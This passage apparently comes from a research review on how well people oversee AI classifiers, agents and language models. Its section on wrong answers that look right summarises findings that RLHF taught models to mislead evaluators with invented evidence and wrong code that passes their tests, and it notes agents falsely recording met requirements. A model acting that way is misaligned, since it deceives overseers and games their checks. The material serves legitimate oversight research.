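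He and colleagues suggest that seeing the system's weaknesses early discouraged people from relying on it. In the group that saw the failures first, the share who switched to the system's advice when it was right fell from 43 to 29 percent. But the changes did not differ significantly among the four groups, which included a control group. Sessions averaged 51 minutes, so tiredness could have lowered everyone's performance. The study therefore gives no good evidence that debugging improved people's reliance on the system, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

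The exercise also made the system look far less accurate than it was to anyone who took its eight reviews as a fair sample. The researchers had chosen the reviews to show the system's strengths and weaknesses equally, so its advice was right on only four of them. Real debugging sessions can mislead people in the same way when the program selects items whose predictions are uncertain.

In this case, though, people's estimates were too low before the exercise began. Across all four groups, they thought the advice had been right on 5.8 of the first ten reviews, and gave almost the same figure for the last ten. They also thought their own final answers were better than the advice, although those answers were considerably worse.

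This underestimate may have a simple cause. Outside the exercise, nobody told participants which reviews were genuine, so they could judge the advice only by comparing it with their own opinion. Suppose a person is right with probability $r$ and the system with probability 0.8, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on a share of reviews equal to

$$0.8r + 0.2(1 - r) = 0.2 + 0.6r$$

Someone who guesses ($r$ = 0.5) will agree with half the advice. If she counts every disagreement as the system's mistake, she will think the system is 50 percent accurate. Even someone who is right 90 percent of the time will agree with only 74 percent of the advice.

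The published averages fit this fairly well. Participants' final answers matched 66 percent of the advice. They had switched to the advice on about 31 percent of the reviews where they first disagreed with it, so their first answers must have matched only about half of the advice. Their estimate of 58 percent lies between those two figures.

He and colleagues found that people who did worst on the first ten reviews also had the lowest opinion of the system. The bottom quarter thought it was right on 4.7 out of ten, and the top quarter on 6.9. The researchers think that underestimating the system may be the main reason why people relied on it too little and did badly. Doing badly could also lead people to underestimate the system, since those who are bad at spotting fake reviews will disagree with good advice more often and so think less of the system.

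In face detection, people can see whether a box is in the right place, so their errors in estimating accuracy come from how they remember and weigh what they saw. With the hotel reviews, however, many people couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so correcting a model is unlikely to give them an accurate opinion of it unless someone supplies the answers.

### How a wrong opinion affects oversight

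A reviewer's opinion of a model matters most when she can choose whether to keep checking its work. Suppose a model sorts her email, and checking an email's folder takes her 10 seconds, while a misfiled email takes her a minute to deal with later. Checking saves time if more than one email in six is misfiled, or if the sorter's accuracy is below about 83 percent. If the sorter is right 80 percent of the time but she thinks it has improved to 88 percent, as people in the text experiments might have, she will stop checking when it would still save her time, and a fifth of her mail will keep going to the wrong folder.

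Too low an opinion of a model does less damage when a user can easily judge the items herself. She wastes some time on unnecessary checks. When she can't judge them well, her low opinion leads her to reject good outputs. The hotel participants stuck to their own wrong answers about 70 percent of the time when the advice could have corrected them. She may even stop using the system. Honeycutt and colleagues mention a case, reported by Parasuraman and Riley, in which train operators who distrusted automatic alarms turned them off, and accidents increased.

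However, none of these experiments measured whether people checked the model more or less as their opinion of it changed. Honeycutt and colleagues had everyone review every item, and people in the debugging exercise couldn't skip items either. People's reported opinions of a system may also have little to do with how they use it. In the study by He and colleagues, people with a general tendency to trust automation rated the system as more trustworthy but did not rely on it significantly more. In the first experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, people's agreement with the model shifted slightly on difficult images, but their ratings did not change. It is reasonable to think that a mistaken opinion of a model leads to worse oversight, but this is still mostly an inference.

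In the 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues advise developers to use feedback to give people a sense of influence, and to avoid relying on them for objective corrections. This may make people like a system more, but a developer who wants to repair a face detector needs accurate information about where the faces are. People's higher opinion of a system may also be mistaken, as in the text experiments, where people believed the model had improved when it hadn't.

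A more direct remedy would be to give the reviewer a count so that she doesn't have to rely on memory. After each session, the program could report how many outputs she had changed, preferably from a random sample of items. None of these studies tried this. It should work for faces, where reviewers recognise nearly all the errors. For the hotel reviews, the count would have to come from reviews whose authors are known, because otherwise it would only show people how often the advice had matched their own opinion.

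## Do these findings hold for language models and agents?

Most of the classifier studies rely on reviewers who know the right answer. In the first hockey and baseball experiment, for example, participants named the right sport for 91 percent of the emails. People who know a subject that well can recognise an error immediately.

Language models write text or carry out tasks, and their users often can't judge the result at a glance. An agent is a language model that works in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Suppose someone asks an agent how much her family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. She doesn't know the answer, so to check it she has to look up the prices herself or read through what the agent did, which takes time that the email participants didn't need. If the agent is usually right, she spends most of that time confirming correct answers.

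The model may also be more accurate than its user, who may then do worse by relying on her own judgment, as the participants in the hotel review study did. But checking an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, someone who couldn't write a program may still be able to run it and see that it fails.

### Checking an agent's answer

The aquarium question comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of 12 people each. All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and leaves a trace, a record of its plan, actions and screenshots.

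In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could step in at any time. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault, which happened six times, was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

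In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to screenshots, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published percentages imply that they caught 9, 12 and 15 of 23 wrong answers respectively. Each summary came with different tasks, so the checklist may simply have had the easier ones. Over all the tasks, participants caught about half of the wrong answers and failed to accept 3 of 36 right ones. (They could also reply that there wasn't enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.)

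Participants who accepted an agent's wrong answer often said they did so because its process looked reasonable. The spurious features in earlier sections involved the opposite problem, where the model predicted the right label for a bad reason.

In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace and linked each requirement to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this version and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the published averages.

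| | Ordinary trace | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The checklist did not help people catch more errors. It may have helped them work faster, but the confidence interval for the time saved includes zero. More worryingly, people using the checklist were no less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. With the ordinary trace, they were less sure of the wrong ones, so an organisation could have sent the doubtful cases to a second reviewer. The average confidence in wrong answers is based on only 11 missed errors in each condition, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

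This is likely because the checklist followed the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. The researchers made the annotations by hand, so an automatic version could add new mistakes.

Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have made the results for the two versions more similar. The figures probably also overstate how good oversight is in everyday use, because several participants wouldn't put in that much effort outside a study.

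Some tasks also have no single right answer. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. In another task, one of them saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Feedback accuracy doesn't measure much in cases like these, a problem the email-filing studies also had.

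### Finding the step that went wrong

To repair an agent, a person needs to know what caused its wrong answer. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) studied how people find and fix the cause in a team of five agents, where one plans the work and the others browse the web, read files, write code and run it. They picked two questions that the team consistently got wrong; one was how many times a certain baseball player batted in the 1977 season. The agents exchanged 71 messages on one question and 90 on the other, and each log had between 6,000 and 7,500 words.

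Six people with experience of language models had 15 minutes to identify the errors in each of two logs. The researchers told them the right answer, so they didn't have to work it out themselves, but they still read for about ten minutes on average before trying a change. They used the full tool, AGDebugger, for one log and a version that only displayed the messages for the other, and described the errors equally well with both.

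Eight other people then received a list of these errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. AGDebugger let them go back to an earlier message, rewrite it and restart the agents from there. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction and five changed the plan. Only two of the eight people succeeded, both by editing messages near the beginning of the agents' conversation.

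Agents can respond differently each time, so participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times to see whether the improvement is reliable. The pairs in the "why" study of email filing had a related problem, since they couldn't predict what a change to a word would do.

A successful edit fixes only one run. It leaves the agents' standing instructions unchanged, so the agents may make the same mistake on the next question. AGDebugger also let participants change those instructions, but nobody did, apparently for fear of breaking something. The study therefore covers how people review and correct agents' work, but it has no equivalent of the model update that follows feedback in interactive debugging.

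Reading a whole trace carefully takes far longer than these participants had. For *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent traces with labelled errors, machine learning researchers examined every step and then checked the labels in four more rounds. This took about 110 minutes per trace for general assistant tasks and 120 for programming tasks. These checks led to revisions in only about 5 percent of the steps, which suggests the first labels were fairly good, although people may also tend to leave existing labels alone when checking them.

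That reading could often help a reviewer find errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72 percent of failed runs, something before the failure contradicted the error. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on it. A reviewer could in principle use such contradictions to catch an error without knowing the answer herself. The paper analysed agents' behaviour and didn't test whether people would notice the contradictions.

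### Wrong answers that look right

A classifier's wrong label looks the same as a right one, but a language model also writes an argument for its answer, and training can make that argument more convincing. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve some wrong answers, the model may learn to write more like them.

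Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Correct judgments earned higher pay.

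The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Reading, judgments of arguments | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
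|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgments that were wrong before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgments that were wrong after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

RLHF hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved their errors much more often afterward. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Even before RLHF, though, they did only slightly better on the reading task than if they had guessed between the two answers. After RLHF, the reading models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. Incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

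Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and reported serious problems with the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The program cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model never saw the passage. The model answering the questions therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could raise its score mainly by sounding convincing.

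They repeated the training with general preferences, this time using the full passages, a newer model and a prompt that made it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed around 50 percent in the original setup. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. So the missing text can't be the whole explanation, and the choice of model or prompt probably mattered too.

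The original team defends its setup in a reply that appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. The team argues that many companies also have to shorten texts, and that real evaluators don't have time to check long passages either. The second point describes evaluators fairly, but the 2024 paper presented its training as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

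Nobody repeated the part with human evaluators, so their judgments remain valid evidence about how people respond to these particular outputs. Whether ordinary RLHF produces such outputs is much less certain. The programming result is less affected because the program cut off only about 30 percent of the problem descriptions, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also consider the general risk plausible.

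### Help that also needs checking

One proposal is to give reviewers who can't judge an output on their own a model-written critique that points out possible errors. Wen and colleagues cite several projects of this kind and note that most did not test whether the help works on subtle, misleading errors. None of the studies in this section measured whether critiques help people find more errors.

A reviewer who is given a critique also has to judge the critique itself. In the human evaluation for *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), three doctoral students compared critiques of 200 responses and the improved answers that resulted. Any two students agreed on which answer was better 74 to 80 percent of the time, but on which critique was better only 58 to 63 percent of the time. If they always chose between two critiques, guessing would have produced 50 percent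 agreement. A reviewer who can't tell a good critique from a bad one may follow the bad one too, much as the participants with little intuition about incomes followed a classifier's wrong predictions.

Another approach uses agreement between models as a substitute for the right answer. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies it to features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model. No one knows the correct descriptions of these features, so the tool gathers descriptions from three models, shows an expert how far they agree, and suggests which features to inspect. A classifier then learns from the expert's verdicts and labels the rest of the 16,384 features.

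Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models may agree because they share a bias, so they also show scores from three automatic tests, though these tests rely on language models too. Their case study with three experts shows that people can work through a large collection this way, but it can't show how often the experts were right because there were no correct descriptions to compare against.

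### Difficult items, rare errors and detailed feedback

In the face experiments, feedback accuracy was much lower on difficult images. None of the studies of language models compared easy and difficult items of the same kind, so the closest evidence comes from comparing models before and after RLHF. Wen and colleagues counted false approvals only on questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the increase after RLHF came from how the models presented their errors. A language model's output can therefore make the judgment harder, whereas a blurred photograph is equally hard to judge wherever the model puts its box.

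Some parts of a single output are also harder to check than others. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often checked the parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium task, someone could confirm that the agent had multiplied four visits by the right number of tickets but overlook that one of the prices was a guess.

These studies can't show whether reviewers accept more errors from a model that is usually right, because none of them varied the model's accuracy. Half the answers in the third agent study were wrong, and Epperson and colleagues told participants that the runs had failed. In everyday use, people may have less reason to expect an error. One participant in the agent study admitted to switching off mentally when using such systems, but nobody has used these data to measure how much this matters.

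When errors are rare, most rejections could be mistaken even if reviewers stay equally alert. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers perform as they did with the ordinary trace. They would catch about 27 errors and reject about 79 right answers, so roughly three out of four rejections would be mistaken, compared with 2 of 15 in the study. The review would still be useful, since only 2.6 percent of the accepted answers would be wrong instead of 5 percent, but someone would have to recheck each rejected answer. This calculation is only an illustration, because its false alarm rate is based on just two mistaken rejections.

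The most direct test of whether richer feedback is worth the effort used a simulated hopping robot. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of collecting preferences from ten people who work with reinforcement learning. With the standard tool, the reviewer sees two clips of the robot and picks the better one. The new tool shows an overview of all the clips, sorted by similarity, and lets the reviewer compare whole groups, so one decision produces many preferences.

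Participants spent 21 minutes with each tool and gave 87 percent more preferences with the new one. Their error rate was 10.8 percent with the new tool and 12.8 percent with the standard pairwise tool, so they gave about 1.9 times as many correct preferences with the new one. Robots trained on the new tool's preferences scored higher in seven of the ten cases, but the average improvement was not statistically significant, and participants found the new tool more demanding.

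The gain seems to come largely from the number of preferences. In simulations that gave every method the same number, group comparisons chosen by the program did worse than pairs, and groups chosen by a simulated person did slightly but not significantly better than pairs. The researchers had also given participants a simple rule, that the robot that moved further to the right was better, and users of language models often have no such rule. A reviewer also can't take in several long reports at once, as she can with short clips. Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their display would work for the much larger range of outputs that language models produce.

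None of these studies compared how much plain verdicts and detailed corrections improve a language model or agent per minute of the reviewer's time. In the video-description study by Shahriari and colleagues, yes/no answers took much less effort and still trained the models reasonably well. With a long trace, however, most of the effort goes into finding the fault. Once a reviewer has discovered that the agent made up the child's price, writing that down takes only a few seconds more, and a plain "wrong" would leave out what she spent several minutes finding.
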